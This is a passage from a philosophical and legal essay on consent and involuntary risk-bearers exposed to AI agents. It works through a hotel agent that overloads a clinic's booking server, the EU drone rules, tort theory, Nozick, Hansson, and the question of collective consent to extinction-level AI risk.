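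Enoch's solution is that people consent to one thing rather than another. The supplier may validly consent to deal with an AI agent rather than lose the order. That doesn't mean it consented to deal with an agent rather than a human buyer, because the hotel may never have offered that choice. So it matters which options the organisation took away. A hotel that closes its purchasing office can't fairly cite its suppliers' use of the agent as proof that they prefer it.

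Having an alternative at the outset is different from being able to leave later. The supplier could walk away easily on Monday, but leaving was harder on Friday, when four hundred towels already carried the hotel's crest. Being able to leave matters most when a risk continues. The passenger in *Morris v Murray* could not get out in mid-air, but the court still found that he had consented, because he had made his decision on the ground. When a risk lasts for years, as when a company uses someone's medical records, an early decision counts for less if the person can't reverse it. Leaving also has to end the exposure, and closing an account may not do that if the company has already copied the data.

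### Accepting this risk

A boxer consents to his opponent's punches and the injuries that usually follow, but not to a blow from an iron bar. Enoch similarly argues that an owner who lets a good driver use their car has not given permission to a bad driver.

A linen supplier that agrees to negotiate with a hotel's AI agent accepts the risk that the agent will bargain hard, but not the risk that it will send thousands of automated queries an hour to the supplier's catalogue. The supplier bears the second risk involuntarily, even though it knew about the negotiation and could have ended it, because it agreed only to the bargaining.

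Asking permission for each new risk would meet this condition in theory, but Wu and colleagues point out that constant requests defeat the purpose of an automated agent and tire users until they stop reading. They surveyed 205 people about which data they would let an agent share, then built a tool that predicts such decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which means it gets about one in seven wrong. Even a correct prediction shows only that someone would have agreed, which is weaker than actual agreement. The tool also covers only users and their own data, so it could not have asked the clinic's patients for permission.

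### The drone rules' uninvolved persons

EU drone law already has a test of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), people are "uninvolved" if they are not taking part in the drone operation or are not aware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A technician who is helping with the flight but missed the safety briefing is therefore uninvolved, and so is a spectator who heard the briefing but isn't taking part.

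*Regulations on UAS (drone) explained*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists the conditions under which a person counts as involved in a drone operation. She must explicitly consent, for instance to a drone flying over her. The operator must give her instructions for an emergency, and she must not be too busy with something else to watch the drone and get out of its way. A warning printed on a concert ticket isn't enough, because the operator needs each person's own consent and must make sure she understands the risk.

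People walking in the street and spectators at a match are uninvolved. So is a driver whose car a drone passes over, even if the drone never touches the car, because it could distract him and cause a crash. The clinic's patients are in a similar position to the driver, because the hotel's agent harmed them without contacting them or their booking site.

The test covers whether a person knows of the risk and accepts this particular risk. It also requires that the person be able to dodge, which is a physical version of being able to leave. It deals less with pressure, so a junior technician whose boss tells him to stand under the drone might pass if he agrees and keeps his eyes on it. But an operator can apply the test before take-off, because it knows whom it has briefed and who has agreed. Anyone it has missed is uninvolved by default. The CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions*, guidance from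 Britain's aviation regulator on the same term, likewise makes protecting third parties the main concern.

Unlike a drone, the agent's queries were not visible to anyone at the clinic, so nobody there could have avoided them. If a regulator applied the drone test to AI agents word for word, even the linen supplier would probably count as uninvolved, because the hotel never told the supplier's staff what to do if the agent misbehaved. That standard may be too strict for a commercial negotiation between two businesses, but it shows that a business deal usually involves much less than explicit consent.

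### Six hard cases

Suppose someone advertises a used bicycle, and a stranger's AI agent agrees to buy it without disclosing that it is an AI. The seller chose to sell and could have refused, so she voluntarily bears the usual risks, such as a buyer who fails to turn up. But if the agent has made the same offer to twelve sellers and will drop eleven of them on Saturday morning, after each has turned other buyers away, she bears that added risk involuntarily, because she had no reason to expect this from one person looking for a bicycle. Article 50(1) of the AI Act should have helped her. It requires an agent's provider to build in disclosure even when the user is a private individual, because the Act's exemption for personal use covers only the user.

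The receptionist's case changes if the hotel orders her to use the complaints tool and trains her on it. She then knows that AI is involved, and the Commission considers this obvious enough when properly trained staff use an in-house assistant that no further notice is needed. She may still have no real choice. On Dougherty's view, much depends on what the hotel may legitimately demand. It can probably require her to use ordinary office software, much as the coach can require a test, but it can't legitimately dismiss her for refusing to take the blame for whatever the tool writes. If she agrees to take the blame because she fears dismissal, her agreement is invalid. English courts have long been reluctant to find that workers freely accepted a risk that came from their employer. She therefore probably doesn't bear this risk voluntarily, even though she chose to work for the hotel.

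A doctor uses an AI note-taker that listens to the consultation and drafts the medical record, and it might write down the wrong dose. The patient talks to the doctor, not the software, and the Commission lists transcription tools among the systems outside Article 50(1), so that article probably doesn't require anyone to tell her about it. Data protection law may, since the guidelines leave its separate duties untouched. If the doctor explains the tool, asks first and is willing to type the notes himself, she can meet all five conditions. If he doesn't mention it, she effectively meets none of them, because she can't refuse or leave something she hasn't heard of. A patient might also agree because she fears that he will otherwise take less care of her. Under the Subjective Principle her consent is then invalid, even if he would do no such thing. A doctor can reduce that danger by making clear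 that refusing is fine.

A woman pastes her brother's messages into a chatbot and asks whether he is drinking again. The chatbot replies that he probably is, and she tells their parents. Her brother risks a false accusation, and he is an involuntary risk-bearer even if he knows that she asks chatbots about everything. He doesn't know about this conversation, so he can't correct it or leave it, and he isn't entitled to notice under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act because he isn't the one talking to the chatbot. She can accept the chatbot's terms only for herself, so she can't waive his right to complain.

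An open-source maintainer decides which changes to accept into software whose code anyone may read and use. On the project's page, she invites contributions from strangers, accepting that some will be bad. An AI agent might well write a decent one, so an invitation with no restrictions probably covers contributions from agents. It doesn't cover two hundred machine-written changes in a night, or an agent that hides harmful code in a useful repair. She can close the project to outsiders, but then she loses the good contributors too. If she states on the page that she doesn't want AI contributions, an agent that sends one anyway is acting outside the invitation.

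Finally, a pedestrian on a street where driverless cars operate is uninvolved, by analogy with the drone rules. She may recognise a driverless car by the sensors on its roof, and she knows that cars can kill, but staying at home is not a reasonable alternative, and crossing the road gets her away from one car at most. The law doesn't treat her as having given up her claim against a careless human driver just by going out, and it's hard to see why she would have given up more to a company that runs driverless cars.

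| Case | Knows AI is involved | Knows the risk | Has a reasonable alternative | Can leave | Accepts this risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller unaware that the buyer is an AI agent | No | Partly | Yes | Until the sale | Usual risks of a sale only | Voluntary for the usual risks, involuntary for the agent's mass offers |
| Employee ordered to use an AI tool | Yes | Partly | Seldom | By leaving the job | Doubtful | Probably involuntary |
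| Patient whose doctor asks before using an AI note-taker | Yes | Yes, if the doctor explains it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| Patient whose doctor doesn't mention it | No | No | No | No | No | Involuntary |
| Person named in someone else's chat | Usually no | No | No | No | No | Involuntary |
| Open-source maintainer who invites contributions | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | At a cost to the project | Ordinary contributions only | Voluntary for ordinary contributions, involuntary for floods and hidden attacks |
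| Pedestrian near a driverless car | Often | Roughly | No | Only briefly | No | Involuntary |

The rows for the seller and the maintainer show that each bears some risks voluntarily and others involuntarily. Calling someone a voluntary risk-bearer therefore requires naming the risk, just as calling a group primary required naming the company.

### A matter of degree

Several entries in the table are neither yes nor no, which suggests that voluntariness comes in degrees. Enoch thinks the moral effects of consent also come in degrees. Even if boxing is so harmful that it is wrong between willing boxers, punching an opponent who agreed to fight is much less wrong than punching a stranger. Consent can therefore reduce a wrong without removing it.

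The defence of volenti, or voluntary assumption of risk, either succeeds completely or fails, which may be one reason courts are reluctant to accept it. They more often reduce a claimant's damages because he was careless. The size of the reduction varies with how careless he was, which is different from how willingly he took the risk, since a bungee jumper can be both extremely careful and entirely willing.

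Even if voluntariness comes in degrees, a score out of five is a poor measure of it, because some shortfalls matter more than others. A patient who didn't know about the AI note-taker hasn't mostly consented to it, even if she could easily have refused had she known, because she couldn't use her other freedoms without that knowledge. Other shortfalls can matter less. A maintainer who would lose some good contributors by closing her project still has a real choice.

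A rule that has to work before anyone is harmed still needs a cut-off. The hotel's software can't set its query limit according to how reluctantly each patient would have agreed. The drone rules count everyone as uninvolved unless the operator has met specific requirements, so people in doubtful cases are protected. This will wrongly protect some people who were willing, but the opposite default would expose people who never agreed, and the operator can usually tell the two groups apart more easily than they can. A court reviewing one person's case afterwards has more time and more facts, and it can consider how voluntary that person's exposure was.

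### How a person's status changes

Whether a person bears a risk voluntarily can change even when the AI system does not. If the bicycle buyer's agent tells the seller before the sale that it is an AI and is bidding on eleven other bicycles, she can keep her advertisement up until it pays. If she goes ahead, she has accepted the risk that it won't buy hers. If she learns this only on Saturday afternoon, it explains what happened, but she had no chance to accept or refuse the risk.

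Notice makes exposure voluntary only for people who can still act on it. Suppose the clinic warns its patients at noon that the booking page may fail that evening and gives them a telephone number. A patient who rings at one o'clock avoids the risk, but one who is working until the lines close at five hasn't accepted the risk just by knowing about it. The Commission thinks a single prominent notice at the start is enough for most direct dealings with an AI system. It expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, or where people may become emotionally dependent on an AI companion.

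Lock-in can make voluntary exposure less voluntary over time. A hotel's linen supplier may deal willingly with the hotel's AI agent in the first year, but by the third year it has rebuilt its ordering system around the agent and let its other customers go. If the hotel then gives the agent authority to cancel orders without notice, the supplier can complain, but leaving might ruin it. The supplier's original consent was valid, but it covers less and less of what the supplier now puts up with.

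A new use of the system can undo consent more abruptly. The patient agrees to the note-taker because her doctor tells her that its maker deletes each recording once the notes are finished. A year later, the company starts keeping recordings to train a new model. Recordings of her describing her symptoms could now leak, a risk she never accepted and may not know about. Updating the privacy policy does little to inform her if she doesn't read it.

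## The argument that risk without consent needs stronger justification

A patient who agreed to her doctor's AI note-taker and a patient who has never heard of it may run the same chance of a wrong dose in their records. Many people feel that the doctor owes the second patient more of an explanation. The argument behind that feeling is about risk imposition, which means exposing another person to a chance of harm. It has four steps:

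1. Anyone who imposes a risk of serious harm on another person must be able to justify it to that person.
2. Valid consent can justify it.
3. Involuntary risk-bearers have not given valid consent.
4. Whoever puts them at risk therefore needs another justification.

The first step is the most controversial, because someone who cares only about total losses would reject it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives an example that counts against looking only at totals. A chemical factory has a gas leak that only one available person can repair. If the managers send him in at once, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him and ten if they release the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it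 would be unfair and infringe his rights. Ten deaths is a lot to accept for fairness to one man, and Hansson claims only that reason doesn't compel the manager to send him. But most of the difficulty disappears if the repairman volunteers, which a comparison of totals can't explain because the expected deaths stay the same.

The conclusion leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A town can require lorries to have a permit for a residential street and still let them drive at the normal speed. Similarly, the hotel might have a good justification for exposing the clinic's patients to a one-in-ten chance of loss, the same chance that a willing person could accept. Anyone who wants a lower limit for involuntary risk-bearers also has to show that justifications other than consent permit less risk than consent does.

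### A company choosing where to drill

*The problem of imposing risk and the procedural dimension of stakeholder management* (Cohen, 2019) discusses a business-school case about Caprica Energy, a fictional company choosing among three possible drilling sites. Students are asked to balance the company's profit against the potential harm to people living nearby. Cohen thinks this leaves out the question of what gives the company the right to impose risk on those people at all. He argues that its managers can justify doing so only by getting the community's consent.

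This claim is stronger than the fourth step of the argument, which allows other justifications. If Cohen is right, the company can't justify drilling just by choosing the site with the fewest houses nearby or by setting up a generous fund for anyone who falls ill.

Cohen argues that imposing the risk is wrong partly because of its "directedness". A natural reading is that a company choosing among three sites also chooses who will bear the risk, whereas a commuter who drives to work endangers whoever happens to be crossing the road.

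On that reading, the clinic's patients have a weaker complaint than Caprica's neighbours, because nobody at the hotel picked them. The agent's queries were aimed at the linen supplier's catalogue. But if the clinic phones the hotel on Tuesday to say that its booking page is failing, and the manager leaves the agent running, she comes much closer to choosing those forty people. Directedness probably makes a risk harder to justify, but it would be a poor requirement for every case, because a company could then avoid directing its risks at anyone by not finding out who shares a server with its suppliers.

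### A veto for everyone

If only consent could justify imposing a risk, people could not carry on ordinary life. Hansson notes that driving a car in a town slightly raises the risk of death for everyone who lives there, so each resident could forbid it. The driver could in turn forbid the residents to heat their houses with coal. Everyone could block everyone else, and Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Philosophers, including Holm (2016) in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, also call this the problem of paralysis. In the hotel case, the patients could stop the hotel's agent, and the hotel's guests could stop the ambulances that drive past on their way to the clinic.

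Requiring consent only for risks above a certain size would mean choosing a threshold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considered one based on expected harm but could find no principled place to set it. In the natural-rights tradition he was working in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive a minimum risk. If the threshold were a penny, the hotel could expose a patient without consent to at most a one-in-five-thousand chance of losing a £50 appointment. That limit might be sensible for a booking page, but the value of a penny is an odd basis for it.

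Nozick also saw that many acts can each fall below a threshold and still do harm together. A server may handle one hotel's agent but fail when fifty hotels each run one at the same moderate speed. No single hotel causes the failure, and banning all fifty agents would be needlessly strict because the server could handle most of them. Somebody has to decide which agents may run, or how much traffic each may send. Nozick was writing about a "state of nature", a society without a government, where nobody has the authority to decide this. The company that rents out the server has some authority over it, so the problem may be easier to solve for the clinic than for Nozick's imaginary society.

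Hansson proposes starting from each person's right not to be put at risk by others, then asking when others may override it. This approach avoids forbidding every action that puts someone at risk, and it fits the four-step argument, which does not treat consent as the only acceptable justification.

### Compensation

The first alternative to consent is compensation. Nozick asked why a society shouldn't permit any act, provided that whoever does it fully compensates the victims. He defined full compensation as just enough to leave a victim no worse off in her own view.

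One objection to letting people act first and pay compensation afterwards is that the person who acts keeps all the gains. Suppose running the agent fast is worth £600 to the hotel, and the forty patients would together accept £200 to put up with it. If the hotel may go ahead and pay afterwards, it pays £200 and keeps £400. If it had to ask first, the patients could hold out for a share of that £400. Nozick thought the best way to find out what they would have settled for is to let them negotiate.

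He also argued that people fear some harms even when they know they will be fully compensated. A man might envy a neighbour who broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000, but he would feel differently if someone promised him the same sum and told him, "I may break your arm in the next month". People who are never attacked would feel that fear too, and nobody would pay them for it. But few people would spend a month dreading that someone might borrow their car and compensate them for the inconvenience. Losing a routine check-up is probably more like having the car borrowed, but a patient waiting to learn whether she has cancer may well be afraid of losing her scan.

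Nozick did not want to forbid every act without prior consent, since it can be impossible or extremely expensive to find the people affected and ask them. The hotel couldn't have asked the patients, because it didn't know they existed, but it could have lowered the agent's query limit without knowing who they were. The difficulty of asking people is a much weaker excuse when there is an easy way to avoid the risk.

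Nozick listed three ways society can treat a risky act: forbid it, permit it if the person responsible compensates everyone who is harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone at risk. In the hotel case, the second option would give £50 to each of the roughly four patients who lose an appointment, while the third would give £5 to each of the forty patients at risk. The expected cost is £200 either way. Nozick noticed that the people at risk could turn the third option into the second by pooling their payments and giving the money to those who are harmed. He thought paying everyone at risk would be fairer than letting people impose risks on each other without payment, but that working out all the payments would be hugely expensive.

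Money can't compensate for every loss. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. The clinic could repair four lost check-ups by opening for an extra hour on Thursday. It probably couldn't repair four thousand, and extra hours wouldn't help a patient whose tumour became untreatable while she waited.

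Some people who impose risks also can't afford to pay for the harm they might cause. Nozick hesitated to forbid them to act, because many would never hurt anyone. His example is a driver with epilepsy who might drive all his life without an accident. Nozick considered whether the people made safer by a driving ban should compensate the driver for what he loses. The same question would arise if a law required anyone who runs an AI agent to carry insurance, since some private users could not afford it and most of their agents would do no harm. The clinic's patients would have reason to want the rule, but a user whose agent only orders groceries could fairly ask why she should bear its whole cost.

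### Risks that people impose on one another

Drivers don't usually pay each other for the danger of ordinary driving. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, explains that this is because the risk is reciprocal, with each driver putting the others at about as much risk as they put him. In his view, a victim has a right to compensation if she was hurt by a nonreciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from those she imposed on the person who hurt her. Two aircraft flying near each other impose the same risk of collision, so one pilot is liable to the other only if he flew negligently. A homeowner under the flight path poses no danger to the aircraft, so she can recover her losses even if the pilot was careful.

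Fletcher uses the principle to explain two old cases. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a new reservoir burst through a disused shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay. Fletcher the scholar thinks the result would have been different in a textile-producing area, where the neighbours had reservoirs of their own. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but still made the ship's owner pay.

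The second case shows that Fletcher's test is about who should receive compensation, not what people may do. The captain was right to stay at the dock. Likewise, even if the hotel owes the patients compensation, it doesn't follow that they could have forbidden it to use an agent.

The risk the hotel imposes does look nonreciprocal. A patient loads the booking page two or three times in an evening, while the agent sends the shared server thousands of queries an hour. The answer might change if the clinic ran its own agent that slowed the hotel's website while comparing bandage prices. The hotel and the clinic would then resemble the two pilots, but the patients still wouldn't, because they only wanted to confirm an appointment.

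Fletcher also allows excuses, such as that the defendant could not have known about the risk. The hotel might say it knew nothing about the shared server. This is a fair excuse only if the hotel also had no reason to expect that so many queries could slow down other people's websites. It would have no such excuse after the clinic's call.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to give such weight to nonreciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity that created it. In the hotel case, these considerations lead to the same conclusion as Fletcher's test, because the hotel could have slowed the agent down and got the cheap linen, while the patients could do little to avoid the risk.

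Fletcher's and Slavny's views lead to different answers if the patients impose a similar risk on the hotel. Suppose the patients' phone assistants search for cheap rooms for visiting relatives and slow the hotel's website as much as its agent slows the clinic's. The risks are now reciprocal, so under Fletcher's test the patients have no claim for the ordinary level of disruption. But the hotel can change its agent's speed with one setting, while the patients' assistants have no such setting. Slavny's question about who could have avoided the risk therefore still favours the patients. That seems the better answer, because a person who can't control her assistant's speed has not chosen to trade one risk for another.

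### Do the patients gain from AI agents?

The legal philosopher Charles Fried treated such exchanges as a kind of risk pool. In Nozick's account, people would agree to let others impose normal risks of death on them in return for being allowed to impose the same risks on others. Nozick objected that a child who dies from one of these risks never got a comparable benefit. It hardly helps that every adult once faced the same risks as a child, since the child who dies will never be an adult.

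Hansson develops the idea through a series of five rules. The first accepts a risk if it brings a greater benefit to anyone. This would let the hotel run its agent fast whenever its expected saving exceeded the patients' expected loss of £200. The second rule requires a greater benefit for the person at risk. It would forbid the hotel from running the agent fast, because the patients gain nothing from the hotel's linen, but it would also forbid almost all driving past strangers.

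The third rule also allows people to exchange the same risk, as drivers do, if each gains overall. The fourth allows them to exchange different risks. For example, a woman might live near a factory whose product she never uses, but use a product from a distant factory whose neighbours buy what the factory near her makes. Under this rule, the risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

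Hansson then imagines a society in which one class lives in safety and another does all the dangerous work. The fourth rule permits this arrangement even if the workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. His fifth and final rule therefore also requires the system to be equitable, giving each person a fair share of its advantages.

Whether the clinic's patients meet these conditions depends on what AI agents do for them elsewhere. Suppose agents save a patient £60 a year by finding her a cheaper energy tariff, and cost her £50 a year in lost appointments and similar trouble. Her net gain of £10 satisfies the fourth rule, but the system may still fail the fifth if the hotel's owner gains £5,000 and runs no comparable risk. Another patient, who is eighty-five and has no smartphone, may not gain at all unless businesses pass on some of their savings through lower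 prices. An average gain across all the patients would not be enough, because Hansson's rule applies to each person.

A patient who benefits from AI agents in general can still object to how the hotel ran this one, because she could have had nearly all the same benefits if every agent had a reasonable query limit. Similarly, the fact that parents own cars doesn't excuse a driver who speeds past their children's school.

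Hansson notes that his rule also changes what has to be proved. A conventional risk analysis requires reasons to accept a risk as such, while his rule requires reasons to accept that a particular Ms Smith is exposed to it. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) had already raised the question of who should bear the burden of argument in such disputes. If Hansson is right, the burden falls on the hotel. The manager would have to justify exposing this patient to the risk, and cheaper towels would be a weak justification.

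### What people would have agreed to

Another reply relies on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to in fair conditions, for example if none of them knew which position they would occupy. Someone who did not know whether she would be the hotel's owner or a patient would have to choose the agent's speed without favouring herself.

Hansson objects that such people would have no agreed way of choosing under uncertainty. One might compare expected losses and, since these are equal, be indifferent. Another might try to avoid the worst possible outcome. If every appointment is worth £50, the worst outcome is that the hotel overpays by £2,000, and she would choose the fast speed. If one of the appointments is a scan that would find a tumour, she would choose the slow speed. Assuming that everyone follows the same rule would produce an agreement, but the justification would then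 come from the rule, and the agreement would add little.

Contractualists who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the risk. They compare the strongest objections individuals could make, and usually refuse to add up small objections from many people. This approach seems well suited to protecting bystanders, but the result depends on whether they consider each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or the losses people will actually suffer (the ex post view).

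Suppose one person owns the hotel. On the ex ante view, her objection to the slow speed is an expected loss of £200, while each patient's objection to the fast speed is an expected loss of £5. If we may not add the patients' objections together, the owner wins. But if a hundred people own equal shares in the hotel, each expects to lose only £2, and the patients win. Contractualists don't have to measure objections in money, and £5 may matter more to a patient than £200 does to a hotel owner. Still, it would be odd if the patients' safety depended on how many people owned the hotel.

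On the ex post view, a patient whose missed scan would have found a tumour has a much stronger objection than an owner who overpaid for sheets, however unlikely that patient was to be harmed. But almost every large project eventually kills someone. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma for contractualists. If they count actual outcomes, they will struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create, but if they count only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their view differs from adding up costs and benefits. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view as a serious option, while accepting that it seems to forbid many valuable activities.

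Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that compensation is likely to be an important part of any compromise, because prohibiting highly beneficial activities would mean losing too much. But he thinks it is hard to explain on the ex ante view why the victims should receive it. If the hotel's risk was justified to a patient beforehand, she seems to have no complaint left when she turns out to be one of the unlucky four, yet most people would think she does. This is a good reason to separate the question of whether the hotel may run the risk from whether it should pay if things go wrong.

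### When the lack of consent lowers the limit

Consent can justify very large risks, such as flying with a drunk pilot in *Morris v Murray*. The alternatives are more limited. Reciprocity justifies only risks roughly as large as those people impose on one another, and Hansson's final rule justifies only risks that are part of a fair system that benefits each person. Compensation is a poor justification for irreparable harms.

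So a willing person may accept some grave risks that others may not impose on an unwilling one. The consent argument supports a lower limit for these risks, but it gives much less support to one for small risks. A one-in-a-million chance of having to rebook a check-up may be acceptable for everyone, whether or not they agreed to it. The argument also doesn't establish where small risks end, and Nozick's difficulty with the penny example suggests that philosophical argument alone won't determine that boundary.

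### When everyone is at risk

Some possible AI accidents would harm people far beyond a clinic. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström observed that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people before risking their lives.

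Häggström believes the current risk of human extinction from AI is well above 10%, though he accepts that others dispute this. His point about permission doesn't depend on so high a figure. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He is wary of relying on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but thinks a result like this deserves serious weight.

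The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk-bearers stops being useful for a risk of this kind. A developer's senior staff may have accepted the risk, but almost everyone else bears it involuntarily, including the developer's customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot may have accepted that it will sometimes give her wrong answers, but cancelling her subscription would not protect her from a worldwide catastrophe. She is an involuntary risk-bearer, but this gives her no priority over anyone else, because nearly everyone has the same status.

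Most of the replies to the consent argument are also weaker when the risk is human extinction. Nobody could compensate the victims, and Nozick noted that a society that permits harmful acts only when the victims receive compensation in effect forbids any harm that nobody can compensate. The fact that Altman would die too doesn't justify the risk either, because sharing a risk is different from imposing risks on each other. The taxi driver would also be in the car when it fell, but that wouldn't justify endangering the passenger.

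A benefit to everyone is a more promising justification. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI's benefits. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would probably die out within thirty-five releases. A Faust parameter is also a personal judgement, so Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk for himself doesn't entitle him, or Altman, to accept it for anyone else.

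The question is then who may authorise the risk on the public's behalf. Häggström rejects individual informed consent for the same reason as Hansson: if everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. He calls instead for democratically legitimate collective consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition held. *Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, makes a similar demand and suggests a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

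People on the losing side of a vote would still be involuntary risk-bearers, but the vote would provide another justification for exposing them, as the fourth step of the argument requires. How good a justification it is depends partly on who could vote. If Americans elected a government that promised to let OpenAI proceed, a farmer in Kenya who had no vote would face the same risk of extinction as the Americans.

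## The argument that bystanders cannot bargain, inspect or leave

Another argument for protecting bystanders is based on what people can do about a risk before it harms them, and consent as such carries no weight in it. A counterparty can ask for a better price, demand safeguards, check the other side or refuse to deal. A bystander usually can't do any of these things, so someone else has to protect her.

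If the linen supplier hears that the hotel's agent sends thousands of queries an hour, it could add 3% to its price to pay for a faster server, or agree to deal only if the hotel caps the queries. It could also ask another supplier that has sold to the hotel how that went, and sell its towels to someone else if it dislikes the answer. These responses give the hotel a reason to slow the agent down, because a fast agent costs the hotel money.

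The patients can't make using the fast agent more expensive for the hotel. They sell the hotel nothing, so they have no price to raise, and they can't inspect an agent they have never heard of. They could leave the clinic, but that wouldn't affect the hotel.

### Creditors who never lent anything

Legal scholars developed this argument for people to whom companies owe money. A bank that lends to a company is a voluntary creditor, while a pedestrian injured by the company's van becomes an involuntary one once a court awards her damages. The difference matters most when the company can't pay everyone, because shareholders usually have limited liability, meaning they can lose only what they invested.

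Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argue that limited liability makes sense for debts to lenders such as banks, but not for claims by accident victims. A bank can look at the company's assets and charge more interest if they are small. A pedestrian hit by the company's van had no chance to check its accounts beforehand, so the owners alone decide how much of their property she can claim. Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay whatever the company can't pay its accident victims, in proportion to their holdings. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, describes limited liability as a subsidy for business investment that creditors pay for, and thinks this is clearest in the case of accident victims.

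Some evidence suggests that companies take advantage of limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study which found that small firms multiplied unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, apparently to avoid liability. Tobacco and waste companies put their dangerous business into separate subsidiaries. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. An AI company could do much the same by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

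Bebchuk and Fried drew a slightly different line in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (1996) and defended it in a reply to critics (1997). They call a creditor "nonadjusting" if it can't or doesn't change its terms to reflect the company's deals with other creditors. The injured pedestrian is the classic example, because a court sets her damages without regard to how much the company has borrowed. But many voluntary creditors don't adjust either. A supplier owed $800 would spend more investigating the company than it could hope to save. Trade suppliers generally charge every credit customer the same interest rate. Even a bank with a large loan can adjust only to the debts a company already has, not to those it takes on later.

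People who choose to deal with a company therefore cannot always protect themselves from it. Hansmann and Kraakman allow for this by asking whether the victim could have assessed the risk beforehand and declined to deal. If not, they count her as an involuntary creditor even if she had a contract. By that test, if the server fails, a linen supplier that knows nothing about the agent's queries is in the same position as the patients. They would apply the test to categories of victims, so a court would not have to find out what each supplier knew.

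### A $50,000 precaution

A small company stores goods in a warehouse, where an AI agent controls the heating and the battery chargers. The agent has a 1% chance this year of overheating something and starting a fire that does $10 million of damage. An independent cut-off switch would cost $50,000 and remove the risk. The expected damage is $100,000 (0.01 × $10 million), so the switch is worth its price. But the company has only $1 million in assets, and its owners have limited liability.

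Suppose the fire would burn only the neighbours' buildings. If there is a fire, the company pays out its $1 million and closes. Its expected payment is $10,000 (0.01 × $1 million), so it saves $40,000 by going without the switch. The neighbours bear the other $90,000 of expected damage.

Now suppose the fire would burn only the goods that customers keep in the warehouse, and the customers know all these figures. Without the switch, they would want $90,000 off their storage fees to make up for the expected loss that the company couldn't pay. Going without the switch would then cost the company $100,000 ($10,000 in expected damages and $90,000 in lost fees), so it buys the switch.

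These results assume that the company cares only about money, has no insurance and always has to pay for the damage, up to the limit of its assets. They also assume that the customers know the odds, can see whether the switch is there and can take their goods elsewhere. A conscientious owner might buy the switch to protect the neighbours. A company with more than $5 million to lose would buy it out of self-interest, because its expected payment would exceed $50,000.

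Borrowing makes matters worse for the neighbours. Under US bankruptcy law, secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, get paid before accident victims. If $600,000 of the company's $1 million came from a bank loan secured on its assets, the neighbours would get at most $400,000, and the owners' expected loss from a fire would fall to $4,000. Bebchuk and Fried point out that a company can bargain for a lower interest rate by in effect selling the bank money that would otherwise go to accident victims.

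### When customers know too little

If the customers don't know about the fire risk, they ask for no discount, and the company leaves out the switch just as it did when only the neighbours were at risk. Partial knowledge may not help either. Suppose the customers know that half of all such warehouses have a switch but can't tell which ones. They ask every warehouse for $45,000 off. A company that installs a switch gets no better price for it, so it spends $50,000 to save $10,000 in expected damages. No company that thinks this through will install one. Once the customers realise this, they will ask every warehouse for $90,000 off. That discount fully compensates them on average, but their goods are no safer.

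Many fires would harm both customers and neighbours. Let *s* be the share of the damage that falls on informed customers, and suppose all the victims share the company's $1 million in proportion to their losses. Doing without the switch then costs the company $10,000 + *s* × $90,000. This exceeds $50,000 if *s* is above four-ninths (about 44%).

| Who would bear the damage | What the company saves by buying the switch | Does it pay $50,000 for one? |
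|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | $10,000 | No |
| Informed customers only | $100,000 | Yes |
| Customers unaware of the risk | $10,000 | No |
| Customers who can't tell which warehouses have a switch | $10,000 | No |
| Half informed customers, half neighbours | $55,000 | Yes |

In the last case, the neighbours get protection they did nothing to obtain. The clinic's patients could benefit in the same way, because their booking page runs on the same server as the linen catalogue. If the supplier insists on a query cap to keep its catalogue working, the booking page stays up too. But the supplier might just as easily ask the hotel to send its queries in the evening, when the supplier's customers have gone home and the patients are trying to confirm their appointments.

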